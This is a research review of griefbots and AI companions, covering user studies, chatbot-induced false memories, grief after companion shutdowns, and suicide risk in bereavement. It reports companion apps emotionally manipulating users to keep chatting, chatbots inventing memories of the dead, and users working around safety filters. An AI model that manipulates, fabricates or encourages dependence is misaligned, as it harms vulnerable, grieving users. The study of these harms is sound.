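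People forgave factual mistakes more easily. Xygkou and colleagues also found that people put up with inaccuracies if the chatbot had a few traits that reminded them of the dead person. In China, a man whose simulated uncle kept forgetting things reasoned that this was normal at his uncle's age. Others corrected the chatbot, including a woman who told her simulated father that he had never talked to her that way.

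In Manning and colleagues' study, GPT-4 had only the participant's description of the dead person's personality and way of talking, not their letters or messages. One participant was struck by the line "Are you taking care of your heart, not just everyone else's?" and wondered where it had come from. Almost any affectionate relative might have asked that, but the participant connected it with a particular person. Stage mediums rely on the same effect when they make a general remark and let someone in the audience recognise a dead relative in it.

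So a user's feeling that a griefbot talks exactly like the dead person is poor evidence that what it says is true. A company could also make a griefbot more convincing by improving its tone without making what it says more accurate.

### Talking to the narrator

Most participants preferred the version that spoke as the dead person. It felt closer and more alive, and one woman said it had given her closure she badly needed. A minority preferred the third-person version. One of them found the version that spoke as the dead person "almost too real". Another participant thought the third-person version was less scary but slightly inhuman.

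The researchers had expected the two versions to produce different conversations, but several people started calling the third-person narrator "grandma" or "grandpa" as soon as it had introduced itself. One man asked it, as if speaking to his grandfather, whether he was on the right path. The chatbot answered in the third person with what his grandfather would have said, and the man replied that it sounded like his grandfather. Nobody treated the first-person version as a narrator.

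Some users will talk to the dead person even if a griefbot refers to that person in the past tense, so this design may not remove much of the risk. Talking to the dead person doesn't show that these users were confused. People talk to gravestones without mistaking them for the person buried there, and one participant explained, "I don't see this chatbot as a person, but I still say 'you.'" The man who asked for advice also went along with the third-person answer, so the framing had some effect on him. Forty minutes is too short to tell whether that effect would grow or fade over a year of evening use.

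### Memories of things that may not have happened

According to Li and Lan, their participants' memories of the dead typically changed in a certain order. At first the chats strengthened real memories. A 19-year-old said her memories of her grandmother were vague when she recalled them alone and became deeper when she talked with the simulation. This happens partly because people tell the chatbot the stories they care about, and it repeats them back.

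The picture of the dead person then became kinder. Participants chose what to put in, and one left out anything that might shame the family. A woman whose father had been stubborn and stern said she would gradually forget that side of him because she didn't want him to become like that. Complicated grief treatment does the opposite, since its later memory exercises include asking what was annoying about the person. But mourners also idealise the dead without chatbots, and Li and Lan had no comparison group, so they can't say how much the chatbots added.

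Finally, some people brought the simulation into their present lives. One young man sent his simulated grandfather new photographs of their village and felt that the relationship was continuing. In such conversations the chatbot has to produce material that nobody gave it, which is how the story about the scarf arose.

In November 2026 the journal *Philosophy & Technology* published *Conversational AIs and Mnemonic Distortion*, in which the Oxford philosopher Helena Ward names this risk. According to SmarterArticles' account of her argument, mnemonic distortion occurs when false material from a simulation becomes part of someone's memory of the dead person. Ward accepts that memory is unreliable anyway, and that a sister's version of a family holiday can also change how someone remembers it. A griefbot is different because it presents a sentence the dead person really wrote, a reasonable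 guess at their opinion and a pure invention in the same voice on the same screen.

Ward compares using a griefbot to reading a biography of an author one knows well. Much of the biography is familiar and correct, so the reader trusts the unfamiliar parts too and ends up with a slightly different picture of the author. If some of those parts were invented, the reader couldn't tell which from the text. Ward thinks griefbot users are in a worse position than this reader, because people overestimate the accuracy of language models, trust a source more when it responds to them, and may think less clearly while grieving.

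On this argument, it makes little difference if a user wants only to feel close to the dead person. Someone who asks a simulated father about the day's news still comes away with a belief about what he would have thought of it. Manning and colleagues' participants went further and often asked about things they had forgotten or never known. A model working from a short description could only guess at those answers, which are the ones the user is least able to check.

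Experiments outside bereavement suggest that Ward's worry is realistic. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), 200 people watched a video of a crime and then answered questions, five of them misleading. Those interviewed by a language-model chatbot formed more than three times as many false memories as a control group. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* describes a related experiment in which Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues had chatbots slip small falsehoods into a conversation.

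AI can mislead people without anyone intending it to. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) reports a study in which researchers asked two consumer AI systems for neutral summaries of short clips of a car hitting a pedestrian. Nineteen of the 20 summaries left out the collision. When people who had watched a clip read a summary with a wrong detail, their memory of the clip tended to shift towards the summary.

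These participants were remembering something they had just seen happen to strangers. A griefbot user may be trying to remember an afternoon from when she was six, while a voice she loves tells her how it went. The effect could well be larger for her, because her real memory is fainter and the only other witness is dead. But she knows she is talking to a program, and she may care enough about the truth to be suspicious.

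The woman with the scarf could tell Li and Lan about the story because she had doubted it. Someone who had accepted a similar story would remember it as part of her childhood and have nothing to report. Interviews therefore can't show how common false memories of the dead are, and they probably miss the ones people fully believe.

Researchers could better test whether griefbots create false memories by studying users who agreed to share their chat logs. They would pick out incidents that the griefbot mentioned but the user had never supplied, and mix them with equally plausible incidents that the griefbot had never mentioned. Some months later, they would ask the user which incidents really happened. If users vouched for the griefbot's inventions more often than for the other incidents, the chats would be the likely reason. So far, researchers have looked more closely at the products than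 at what users remember. *Synthetic afterlives* (Kidd and Nieto McAvoy, 2025) examined how four digital legacy services handle memory, but this can't show what their customers remember later.

Ward thinks the risk depends on how a griefbot is designed. The Chinese interviews partly support this. If the simulated grandmother had said it didn't know about the day in the photograph, the woman would have had nothing to misremember, though she might have been disappointed.

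### Two mourners in the press and on television

The best-known accounts of individual mourners are older than most of this research. In 2021 the *San Francisco Chronicle* published Jason Fagone's article about Joshua Barbeau, whose widely reported case Manning and colleagues mention. Barbeau, a Canadian, used Project December to simulate his late fiancée, Jessica, from her old messages. Early in the conversation he told the chatbot that she had died and that he was using a program to imitate her texts. At the time, Project December limited the amount of conversation with each simulated character, and Barbeau saved some so that it would not run out.

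Barbeau brought up the death himself, which the griefbot would not have done. Any user can do this, but mourners who can't bear to think about the death are unlikely to, and the cognitive-behavioural model predicts the most trouble for them. The limit on Barbeau's use of the simulation led him to ration it, which kept him from talking to it every night, but the limit also meant that he had a second loss to put off, the loss of the simulation.

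In *Meeting You*, the producers planned much more of Jang Ji-sung's meeting with her daughter, Na-yeon. Jang put on a virtual-reality headset and found Na-yeon in a virtual park. The simulated Na-yeon told her mother that she was no longer in pain, and the meeting ended with the girl going to sleep. Jang later compared it to a dream she had always wanted to have. Because it was a single meeting with a prepared ending, it was in some respects closer to an imaginal conversation than to a griefbot on a phone, although Jang did not supply her daughter's lines.

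Neither account shows what usually happens, because journalists and producers look for people with a striking story. They would not have covered someone who paid $10 for Project December, found the result a bit silly and stopped using it.

### What a griefbot says about where it is

Christi Angel, who appears in the 2024 documentary *Eternal You*, used Project December to simulate her dead partner. The simulation produced a message about hell that nobody had planned.

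The program had no information about where Angel's partner was. A language model continues a conversation plausibly, and in many stories the dead speak from somewhere terrible. A reader without religious beliefs would find the message in bad taste, but Angel is a Christian, and for her hell is a place where a person might actually be. The message could hurt her even if she knew the program wasn't her partner, because it described something she could fear was true.

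As with sensed presences, much of the comfort depends on the dead person not seeming unhappy or stuck somewhere. A griefbot can make a mourner's partner seem that way in a single sentence, and she can't disprove it with anything she knows about her partner's life.

A griefbot's claim to be at peace is as much a guess as a claim to be in hell. A producer had approved the line in which Na-yeon said she was no longer in pain, and many parents would long to hear it. Claims of peace will upset far fewer people, but they could offend a user who doesn't believe in an afterlife, or mislead one who does if she takes the reply as a sign.

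Some mourners in the interview studies came close to treating the conversation as contact. One of Manning and colleagues' participants remembered her grandmother promising, many years before, to visit her after death. After chatting with the first-person version, she wrote, "Thank you for following through on your promise to visit me", and asked her to come again. She may have meant this literally, half literally, or as a way of talking to someone she missed. The idea of a visit came from her own history. Some users would still experience a visitation even if a griefbot's maker kept every mention of the afterlife out of its replies.

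An AI that speaks about the dead person in the third person can still imply that they exist. One of Manning and colleagues' examples of this style is "Jenny wants you to know that she misses you." The sentence avoids impersonating Jenny, but it presents her as someone who exists now and has feelings about being apart, much as a medium would when passing on a message.

The comparison with mediums is old. Morris and Brubaker mention that spiritualists in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries tried to reach the dead with telegraphs, radio-wave detectors and later wireless radio. In October 2026 IFLScience's *AI Griefbots Promise The Chance To Talk To Digital "Ghosts"* asked experts whether griefbots continue that tradition. A medium claims to be in touch with the dead, whereas researchers such as Manning and colleagues tell people plainly that they are using a simulation. The replies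 can still imply contact when the simulation describes what the dead person is doing or feeling today.

One answer in the Chinese study avoided most of these problems. A woman's simulated grandmother wrote that it wished to hug her, then added, "I can only hug you in emptiness, I'm sorry." The reply made no claim about heaven or hell, and it made clear that a hug was impossible without ending the conversation or breaking its mood. The woman was deeply moved and told her grandmother that she was sorry too. Li and Lan describe the two as sharing the experience of a hug that couldn't happen. This is only one reply, which the model may have produced by luck, but it suggests that a griefbot can acknowledge the separation and still be tender.

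The plainest answer to "Where are you now?" would be that the speaker is a program working from the dead man's messages and has no information about where he is. Users who want the illusion would dislike this answer, but they could still ask what he believed about life after death, which his messages might contain.

### Fear of depending on it

Participants often worried about using a griefbot too much. One woman in Manning and colleagues' study preferred the first-person version but feared she would come to rely on the voice. A man who knew he tended to lose himself in digital things doubted he would like the person he became after months of use. They worried more often about other people's use. One woman thought her brother, who was still asking months later how the dead person could have done this to him, might question a griefbot endlessly because no answer would be enough. Such questioning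 resembles the rumination on injustice that the Oxford Grief Study measured.

One griefbot user in China called hers a crutch that could support her for a moment. Another, who had simulated a friend, feared he would invest his feelings in an AI and be hurt again when he remembered what it was. Li and Lan found that illogical answers, or ones that contradicted a shared memory, often broke the illusion and made people reconsider what they were talking to.

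Xygkou and colleagues' participants said much the same about Project December, which at the time ran on GPT-2 and GPT-3 and sometimes produced nonsense. Current models make such mistakes much less often. If people relied on the glitches to keep some distance, a better griefbot could be harder to stop using, and these studies would underestimate the risk. But better models would also spare users the frustration of talking about their feelings to a program that has lost track of the conversation, and it's hard to say which effect would matter more.

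### Who would want one

Public surveys suggest less enthusiasm for griefbots than the interviews do. *AI ghosts are a 'tool of our age'* (Beauchemin, July 2026) reported a survey in which most Canadians said they would not use a griefbot to ease the pain of losing their partner. Manning and colleagues cite two surveys from 2025. One, of bereaved relatives of cancer patients, found that older people were more likely to resist griefbots on ethical grounds. The other found that people were most willing to use them for emotional support, relief from negative feelings and escapism. The last two motives are a concern under the approach-avoidance hypothesis because they may reflect a wish to escape from the loss.

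People are not very good at predicting how such an encounter will feel. In *Artificial resurrection*, Metzger (2026) quotes a member of the Colorado team saying they had expected participants to find the chats creepy and uncomfortable. Most participants did not. But all 16 had volunteered to talk with a simulated relative, and the Canadians who said no in the survey presumably would not have volunteered. The survey and the study are compatible if griefbots appeal to a minority who tend to like them.

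### What nobody has measured

When Marketplace interviewed Jack Manning in October 2026, it introduced the study's results as positive, which they were in the sense that people liked a 40-minute session. None of the three studies reports grief scores from before and after use, so none can show whether anyone's grief eased or worsened. They also had no control group of similar mourners without a griefbot. Grief eases for most people, so a woman who feels better after six months with a simulated grandmother might have improved just as much without one.

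The studies' recruitment methods also favoured people with good experiences. Li and Lan included only people who had kept using a simulation for at least a month, which excluded anyone who had a bad experience and quit sooner. Xygkou and colleagues looked for mourners in chatbot forums and found nobody who had failed to form a connection. Manning and colleagues rightly asked participants about their emotional readiness before starting, but those participants were probably steadier than a company's customers. Xygkou and colleagues, like Li and Lan, acknowledge that their recruitment may have shaped the accounts they heard.

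The largest gap in these studies is evidence about people with prolonged grief disorder. At the rate found in representative samples, about two of the 52 participants across the three studies would have had the disorder, and the researchers did not report testing for it. The expected number is probably even lower because more than half of the participants in the two newer studies had lost a grandparent. The deaths most likely to lead to the disorder, such as the loss of a child or a violent death, are rare or absent in all three studies. The findings therefore apply best to young adults who have lost a grandparent and would probably have been all right anyway.

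Follow-up is also missing. Some of the people in China had used a griefbot for two years, but Li and Lan interviewed them only once and relied on their memories of the earlier months. If chatting with a simulation changes memory, those recollections are not a reliable record of how the dead person seemed to them at the start.

Aarhus University's *Conversations with the dead* describes a doctoral project that will add to this evidence through interviews and ethnographic work with griefbot users and some quantitative work on how common griefbots are. Reliable figures on how many mourners use griefbots, and whom they have lost, would at least show how closely the people in these interviews resemble other users. Any study that follows griefbot users over time would also need to track those who stopped after the first night.

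## Studies of users who mourn an AI companion

When a company closes or changes a companion app, some users describe it as a death, even though the chatbot may still answer them. Researchers have studied three such episodes closely, and a much larger one followed in China in July 2026. The studies record what people felt and wrote in the days or weeks around a loss but, like the interviews with griefbot users, contain very little about how those people were doing a year later.

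### Replika, February 2023

On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content on the app. Replika responded by removing erotic role-play for users everywhere, without telling them. Companions that had flirted with users the day before began replying "let's change the subject". Users on Reddit wrote about rejection and heartbreak, and moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March the company let anyone who had joined before February return to the old version.

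De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, collected 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141. Because total posts quadrupled, the negative share rose less steeply, from about a quarter to over a third. No similar rise occurred in the same weeks of 2022.

Posts containing phrases from a mental health word list, such as "I feel alone", rose from 4 to 63, which was still under 1% of the total. Posts mentioning a refund rose from 3 to 321. The researchers read 100 posts that their software had classed as sad, and 40 were about losing the Replika itself. Some users were mourning, but many others were angry about losing something they had paid for.

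De Freitas and colleagues also asked 120 Replika users to rate, on a 100-point scale, how much they would mourn various things if they ceased to exist. Replika averaged 64, a pet 75 and a favourite brand 47. In an experiment with 320 users of companion apps, people imagined an update that made their companion cold towards them. Their mourning averaged 51, or 39 if the company also offered a way back to the old version. Mourning averaged 40 among users who imagined an improvement that let their companion be in love with more than 600 other people at once, compared with 21 among those who imagined one that made it better at language.

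These ratings suggest that people mourn a change in the relationship more than a loss of features, but the ratings are only guesses about an imagined loss.

### Soulmate, 2023

Later in 2023 the companion app Soulmate closed for good. Its users knew beforehand, and Jaime Banks, who studies people's relationships with machines, saw them discussing the closure online. According to Scientific American, Banks obtained ethics approval for a study within about 24 hours.

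Banks (2024), in *Deletion, Departure, Death*, asked 58 users open-ended questions in the days before and after the shutdown. Most described the loss as a death, either literally or as a metaphor. They understood what they had been talking to. Banks told Scientific American that they said something like "even if it's not real, my feelings about the connection are". Syracuse University, where Banks works, reports that a few people were only disappointed, while others were deeply distraught and supported each other in forums.

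Because users knew of the ending in advance, they often worked out with the companion what to do about it. Unlike someone who has been widowed, they could also plan to recreate the companion on another platform, and most saved its persona for that purpose.

### GPT-4o, August 2025

On 6 and 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. People protested on X under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as a legacy option. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag, made by only 381 accounts from 6 to 14 August.

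About 27% of the posts expressed an attachment to the model, for example as a friend or a source of comfort. One user, who had a companion called Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." In 13% of posts, people expressed a practical dependence on GPT-4o because they had built their work around it. About 6% expressed both attachment and dependence. Most posts did not mention a bond, even though the protest became known for its grief.

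Lai also tested whether the loss of choice contributed to the protest. Of the 31 posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% also made claims about users' rights, compared with about 15% of the rest. Language about grief and friendship was no more common in those 31 posts than in the others. The numbers are small, but they suggest that consulting users could reduce protest without easing their grief.

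Most Soulmate users had tried to move their companion to another service, but few of the #Keep4o posts were about doing this. Lai explains the difference using a distinction from Banks's study. People who think of their companion as data or an idea can try to "reincarnate" it somewhere else, but those who think it exists only in one company's system cannot. Rui's user could only try to persuade OpenAI to reverse its decision.

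### The Chinese shutdowns of July 2026

New Chinese rules that took effect on 15 July 2026 forbid providers of humanlike AI services from fostering emotional dependence. In response, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, the country's two largest consumer AI apps, shut down the custom characters that users had built. The apps gave about ten days' notice, according to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*.

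Doubao kept old conversations readable until 15 October, while Qwen offered no such period, according to The Next Web's *Doubao's AI companions are gone*. The Next Web also reported that neither app offered a way to transfer characters, but Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* describes a three-month window for moving Doubao characters to Maoxiang, another ByteDance app. Users who tried it told Sixth Tone that the result wasn't the same. *'I still miss him'* (Fu, 2026) reports that others uploaded their chat histories to unrelated apps in the hope of resurrecting a partner.

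Some of the lost characters were griefbots, and Just Security mentions users mourning personas modelled on dead relatives or partners. Users of online memorials said they feared this kind of second loss. Most of the people in the Fudan University study had used Doubao, so some of them may have lost a griefbot this way, and it would make sense to interview them again.

One woman, surnamed Chen, had modelled her Doubao character on a living ex-boyfriend and exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it. She told Sixth Tone that it kept her clinging to the past, and she came to value it above her memories of the real man. The character was probably bad for her, but the shutdown did not help her give it up. She then transferred her data to Maoxiang and paid for another copy elsewhere.

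### Repairing the companion or leaving it

The widest study of these endings is *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026). The researchers gathered 307,717 posts from five Reddit communities, mostly the one for Character.ai, and used a language model to pick out posts about endings, including updates, shutdowns, bans and users' own decisions to leave. They then read samples of about 100 posts at a time until they stopped finding new patterns, after about 800 posts.

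The study therefore rests on those 800 posts, not on the full collection of 307,717. The language model flagged 86,551 posts as being about an ending, which is probably far too many. When the researchers read 500 random posts, only 50 were about an ending. The same share of the full collection would be about 31,000 posts.

Many users thought of the companion as separate from the company's software, and wrote that an update had trapped or possessed a companion who was still intact underneath. People who saw the change as reversible tended to keep trying to repair it by reloading old conversations, rewriting instructions or looking for ways around a safety filter. One of them repeatedly fed archived letters and adventures to a new chatbot and waited for the companion to "glitch, and die again", a habit the user called an addiction but could not stop.

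People who thought the loss was final, or who had ended the relationship themselves, more often looked back on it and moved on. One user gave up a chatbot with support from others and by following strict rules, including no "one last message" and no replacement character. Another realised through conversations with a companion that they were transgender, came out in real life, and then said goodbye to the companion because they did not want to spend that life "hiding in a digital space".

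Leaving by choice can still hurt. A married man who had role-played a prince with a female knight uninstalled the app because it was taking over his life, and felt empty and broken afterwards. It's also unclear how much the choice itself helps, because people who are ready to move on are more likely to leave and would probably have coped better with a shutdown too. The forums may make repair look more hopeless than it is, since people whose repairs worked have little reason to keep posting.

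### Why ambiguous loss fits better than death

Ambiguous loss is Pauline Boss's term for a loss that nobody can fully confirm or deny. It affects the family of a missing person, and a man whose wife is still with him but has dementia and no longer seems to be herself. Poonsiriwong and colleagues argue that ambiguous loss explains why so many users got stuck in their grief. The chatbot still replied and the old conversations were still there, but the relationship was not the same.

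The change to Replika in February 2023 comes closest to the dementia example, because the companion kept its name and face while its manner turned cold. De Freitas and colleagues cite research in which people judged that a change in someone's morals or personality did more damage to their identity than a loss of memories. That would explain why a user could feel that their Replika was gone even though it still remembered details about their life.

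The table compares the episodes.

| Episode | Notice | What remained | Could users get the companion back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, 2023 | None | The same character, behaving differently | Yes, after seven weeks, for those who had joined before February |
| Soulmate, 2023 | Yes | Whatever users had saved | Only as a copy on another service |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | Little or none | ChatGPT with a different model | Yes, within days |
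| Doubao, 2026 | About ten days | Conversations to read until October | Only as a copy on another service |

In two of these four cases, the company gave in to complaints and restored the companion, which cannot happen after a death. In the cognitive-behavioural model, a widow's mistaken sense that her separation from her husband is unreal and reversible helps to keep her grief going. But a Replika user who expected in February 2023 that the old companion would return was right. This kind of hope is not a symptom, though it can still take up much of someone's time.

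Soulmate fits the concept least well because it closed permanently on a date its users knew. Most of the remaining ambiguity came from the copies, since a user could always wonder whether a better description would bring the real companion back.

*My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, found that 22% of the discussions about models mentioned a personality drifting although the version had not changed. Without a clear event to explain the change, a user can't tell whether there is anything to mourn.

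Poonsiriwong and colleagues' findings seem to contradict the Replika experiment, in which the option to return to the earlier version reduced mourning. But people in the experiment were told they could definitely go back, whereas many of those on Reddit only hoped they could. Not knowing whether they can go back may do people more harm than knowing either way. In support of this, people in the experiment whose imagined companion had not changed at all mourned slightly more if they heard that they could return to the earlier version (16 points against 8). De Freitas and colleagues suspect that the offer made them wonder what had changed.

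### Is it grief?

Grief over an AI companion can't meet the criteria for prolonged grief disorder, but it might be just as intense. These studies can't show how often it is that intense. Banks collected answers in people's own words. Lai read posts written for an audience, as did Poonsiriwong and colleagues.

The closest thing to a grief score is the mourning scale that De Freitas and colleagues used. Users who imagined losing their Replika rated two statements, that they would mourn it and that life would have less meaning. The scale doesn't measure how long the feelings last or whether the person can still work, both of which matter for a diagnosis. Researchers could adapt most items of the PG-13-R to a companion and give them to users one month and one year after a shutdown. If few users still scored highly after a year, it would be fair to call the users' experience grief but not a disorder.

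Some of the distress may not be mourning. A postgraduate in Kunming named Li told Sixth Tone that she used to talk to her Doubao character, Scaramouche, for more than five hours a day. When he disappeared, she lost a confidant and had to find other ways to fill that time. In the dual process model, the empty hours would be a restoration problem, to be addressed with company and activities. Another user in the same article, who had few friends at school, said mainly that her life had become boring.

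Other people's reactions can make the grief worse. Poonsiriwong and colleagues use Kenneth Doka's term *disenfranchised grief*, for losses that society does not regard as legitimate. Banks warns that people may go through deep grief without support if nobody recognises it. Chen Yu, who researches AI companionship at Fudan University, told Sixth Tone that users can recover only when others acknowledge their distress. His claim is too strong for the evidence, since none of these studies compared people who got sympathy with people who got ridicule. Still, sympathy takes little effort, and a friend can offer it without agreeing that anybody has died.

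### Farewells, pleas and role-played deaths

In all of these episodes, a company ended or changed the companion. There is much less evidence about what happens when the chatbot itself acts out the ending.

The closest experiment is in a working paper by De Freitas and colleagues, described in Harvard Gazette's *'I exist solely for you, remember?'* (2025), on what companion apps write when a user is about to leave a chat. Many replied with emotional manipulation, and users then stayed longer, sometimes sending up to 14 times as much after their goodbye. These users were only leaving for the night. Messages pleading with a user not to delete a companion would apply the same pressure with more at stake, so they would probably keep some people from leaving. None of the studies described here measured that, or how people felt if they deleted the companion anyway.

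Some chatbots take part in plans to preserve them. One Reddit user reported deciding "in agreement with this chatbot" to move the essence of its personality elsewhere. Another was convinced that a companion wanted a better memory "for her own sake". A language model can easily produce such lines because they suit the conversation, but it has no basis for predicting whether a copy on another service would seem like the same character. A promise to live on could comfort a user during a shutdown and then lead them to try one app after another to make it come true. This is a guess, because Poonsiriwong and colleagues did not compare users whose chatbots had promised to return with users who only hoped for this.

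Li's last day with Scaramouche shows that a farewell may not end a user's attachment. They recalled watching fireworks and cooking together. She regarded this as a promise rather than a goodbye, and told him, "No matter what, I will find you again." Afterwards she built similar characters on other platforms and looked for traces of him in every conversation, but each one disappointed her.

These studies did not examine users who role-play a character's death either. Knowing that the story is make-believe may not protect them from distress. The married man knew that his knight was "just lines of code" but was miserable without her. A user in Tianjin who had treated her Doubao characters as a writing tool was still "shocked and helpless" when the notice came.

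It may matter who starts the death scene. A writer who kills off a character has chosen the moment and can bring the character back. If a companion announces unprompted that it is dying, a lonely user has someone to nurse and a reason to return every evening. The second situation looks much riskier, but this is also an inference from the other evidence.

### Designing an ending

Poonsiriwong and colleagues point out that no major companion platform has a deliberately designed ending, and drew screens to show what one could look like. Their companion is a cloud, which people already expect to form and disperse. When the user has made progress, such as contacting a friend despite social anxiety, the app suggests that it may be time to finish. In another screen, the cloud proposes the ending and tells the user that the things they practised "leave with you, not with me". A shared ritual then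 acknowledges that the connection meant something but was not real. Other screens clearly mark role-play as fiction and always show an exit button, or help the user write to a real friend.

If a company has to change a model, they recommend that it run the old and new versions side by side for a while, warn users early, and let them export their conversations. Nobody has tested the screens on users.

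The case for planning an ending is strong, since companions will keep changing and users now often hear nothing, then spend weeks guessing what happened. A known date would remove much of the ambiguity, and letting users choose the day within a notice period would give them some control. China's rules now require part of this. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists advance notice when a service closes, a right to copy one's chat history, and a ban on obstructing users who want to leave.

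Having the companion speak the farewell is harder to defend. Users in the Reddit study rarely tried to reverse a change they attributed to the companion's own will, and seemed to respect it as they would a partner's decision to leave. A goodbye in the companion's voice might therefore work, but it would do so by strengthening the belief that someone is there to make decisions. The same study found that people who described their companions in the most human terms also described the most intense grief. A companion in the form of a cloud is less likely to have this effect than a boyfriend with a name and a voice, but most of the companions people mourn are more like the boyfriend.

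Companies could also profit from a moving farewell. They already profit when users linger over a goodbye, and a paid option to save a dying character would be hard to resist. The designers intend the opposite, but a company could copy the deathbed scene without its ending.

Exported conversations cause a similar problem. They let people keep a record of something that mattered to them, but users also load them into other apps to try to bring a companion back. An archive that people can read but can't easily load into another chatbot might preserve the record while discouraging these attempts, though it would annoy users who consider the conversations their property.

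Poonsiriwong and colleagues admit that their designs assume the user has other sources of support. Hollis (2026), in *Tinged with Heartbreak*, followed Andrea, a middle-aged autistic businesswoman who lost her Replika, Xander, to a faulty software update after six months. A screen suggesting that she message a friend would help someone like Andrea only if she had one.

On present evidence, the safest ending is probably a plain announcement in which the company says in its own name what will stop, when, and whether it could ever come back, and leaves users to decide how to spend the remaining days. Companies could test whether a farewell from the companion adds any benefit by offering it to a random half of users the next time they have to close a service. They would then compare how many people in each half were still trying to rebuild the companion six months later, since a beautiful goodbye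 could easily get better reviews on the day and still lead more people to try.

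## The wish for reunion through death, in mourners and in chatbot cases

Users who lost an AI companion to an update or a shutdown mostly tried to bring it back. In a reunion narrative, the user instead joins the companion by dying. Mourners wished for reunion through death long before chatbots existed, and a few researchers have asked them about it. The evidence on chatbots is much more limited, consisting mainly of families' lawsuits, along with a clinical report about a woman who thought she could reach her dead brother.

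### How often mourners want to die

Writers on severe grief often say that about two thirds of patients with complicated grief have suicidal thoughts. The figure comes from *Indirect Self-Destructive Behavior and Overt Suicidality in Patients With Complicated Grief*, for which Szanto, Shear and colleagues (2006) interviewed 149 participants in a trial of complicated grief treatment before treatment began. Half had lost someone more than three years earlier. Since the death, 97 (65%) had wanted to die and 13 (9%) had attempted suicide. Another 43 had not attempted suicide but had deliberately neglected their health or safety because they didn't care whether they lived.

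Later papers sometimes change the wording. *Does 'Time Heal all Wounds?'* (Titlestad and Dyregrov, 2022) refers to suicidal thoughts. The original interviewers asked about "thoughts of wanting to die" and about leaving life or death to chance, so some of the 65% may never have thought of killing themselves.

The patients also reported on their lives before the loss, a period averaging 42 years. In that time, 38 percent had wanted to die at some point and 21 people had attempted suicide. Thirteen people had attempted suicide in the average of five years since the death, a yearly rate about five times as high. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the loss, because the 42 years include childhood, when few people attempt suicide, and because people who were coping well with a death had no reason to apply for the trial.

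Szanto and colleagues found that patients with more severe grief were more likely to have attempted suicide or neglected themselves, even after accounting for depression. The link came mostly from those who had neglected themselves. They averaged 53 on the Inventory of Complicated Grief, compared with 46 among the 13 who had attempted suicide and 43 among those who had never wanted to die. Thirteen people are too few to show whether grief is worse in those who attempt suicide. About half of the 13 had also been bereaved for seven years or more, so their grief may have eased since the attempt.

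Baker, Goetter and colleagues (2016), in *The Influence of Anxiety Sensitivity on a Wish to Die*, found almost the same rate in 51 other patients with complicated grief. Sixty-three percent had wanted to die since the loss, though only two people had attempted suicide. The wish was more common among patients who feared that others would notice their anxiety. Such patients may well find it easier to tell a chatbot than a relative, so they could disclose the wish to a chatbot first.

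Both groups were looking for treatment. Rates in other bereaved people vary widely, according to *Suicidal Ideation in Bereavement* (Molina, Viola and colleagues, 2019), which reviewed the research by cause of death. The review found nine studies of people bereaved by suicide, seven on cancer, and one each on dementia and AIDS. It found none on overdoses or heart disease, and too few overall for a meta-analysis. Between 9% and 49% of people bereaved by suicide had suicidal thoughts, compared with 16.5% to 31.4% after a cancer death and 13.7% after a death from dementia.

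Much of this variation comes from differences in what the studies asked. The 49% had at some time thought of taking their own life, even if they would not actually do it. In another study, researchers used a cut-off on a suicide scale and classed 14.1% of people bereaved by suicide as high risk, compared with 12.7% of those bereaved by other sudden deaths, a difference that was not statistically significant. Molina and colleagues conclude only that bereavement by suicide may carry the highest risk. Rates also vary with the time since the death. In a Dutch study, 26% of relatives had suicidal thoughts two and a half months after the death and 9% had them at eight months, although far fewer people answered the second time.

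Several studies link these thoughts to prolonged grief. In one described by Molina and colleagues, people with severe grief symptoms had about ten times the odds of suicidal thoughts. But the study included only 60 people, all questioned within a month of a suicide, and the plausible range for that figure is about 1 to 90. Baker and colleagues cite a more persuasive study, which followed 309 retirees. Complicated grief was associated with an eightfold increase in suicidal thoughts and behaviour, after the researchers accounted for depression and post-traumatic stress. Titlestad and Dyregrov have since surveyed 234 Norwegians who had lost a relative to drugs, and suicidal thoughts were among the strongest correlates of severe grief. A company that sells griefbots should therefore expect some of its customers to be thinking about dying when they sign up.

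### Wanting to be with the dead person

These rates don't show why people want to die. A widower may want the pain to stop, or feel that he has nothing left to do, without expecting to see his wife again. Szanto and colleagues do not report asking about reunion.

The most direct figure comes from the representative German survey, in which 3.7% of bereaved people often or always wanted to die to be with the dead person. The survey can't show how many of them had thought about acting on that wish.

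*Understanding the influence of suicide bereavement on the cognitive availability of suicide* (Jones, Quayle and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 20 British adults who had lost a relative or friend to suicide. Six described a pull towards reunion. A man in his twenties who had lost his brother recalled that when he was suicidal, much of it was "wanting to be with him". For a mother who had lost her adolescent daughter, the thought of seeing her again was one of the things that made suicide seem like a good idea. She also wanted the pain to stop. Jones and colleagues consider the wish for reunion and the wish for escape a particularly potent combination.

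A woman in her twenties who had lost her sister didn't know what she thought about life after death, but she could still imagine being in a place where they were together and things were better. A person evidently doesn't need a settled belief in an afterlife to be drawn to the idea of reunion, so a griefbot company shouldn't assume that secular customers won't be.

The man who had lost his brother also spoke as though his brother were urging him on. He came up with this invitation himself, as Carol does with Joseph's advice. A griefbot could show him the same invitation on a screen, in his brother's style and in words he had not chosen, and he might find it harder to dismiss than his own thought.

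Twelve of the 20 also said that another person's suicide had made them determined not to take their own lives, because they had seen what it did to everyone else. Six of these 12, along with six other participants, had come to see suicide as more of an option. One man found it comforting that there was a way to stop the pain, but always concluded that he could not kill himself without hurting someone.

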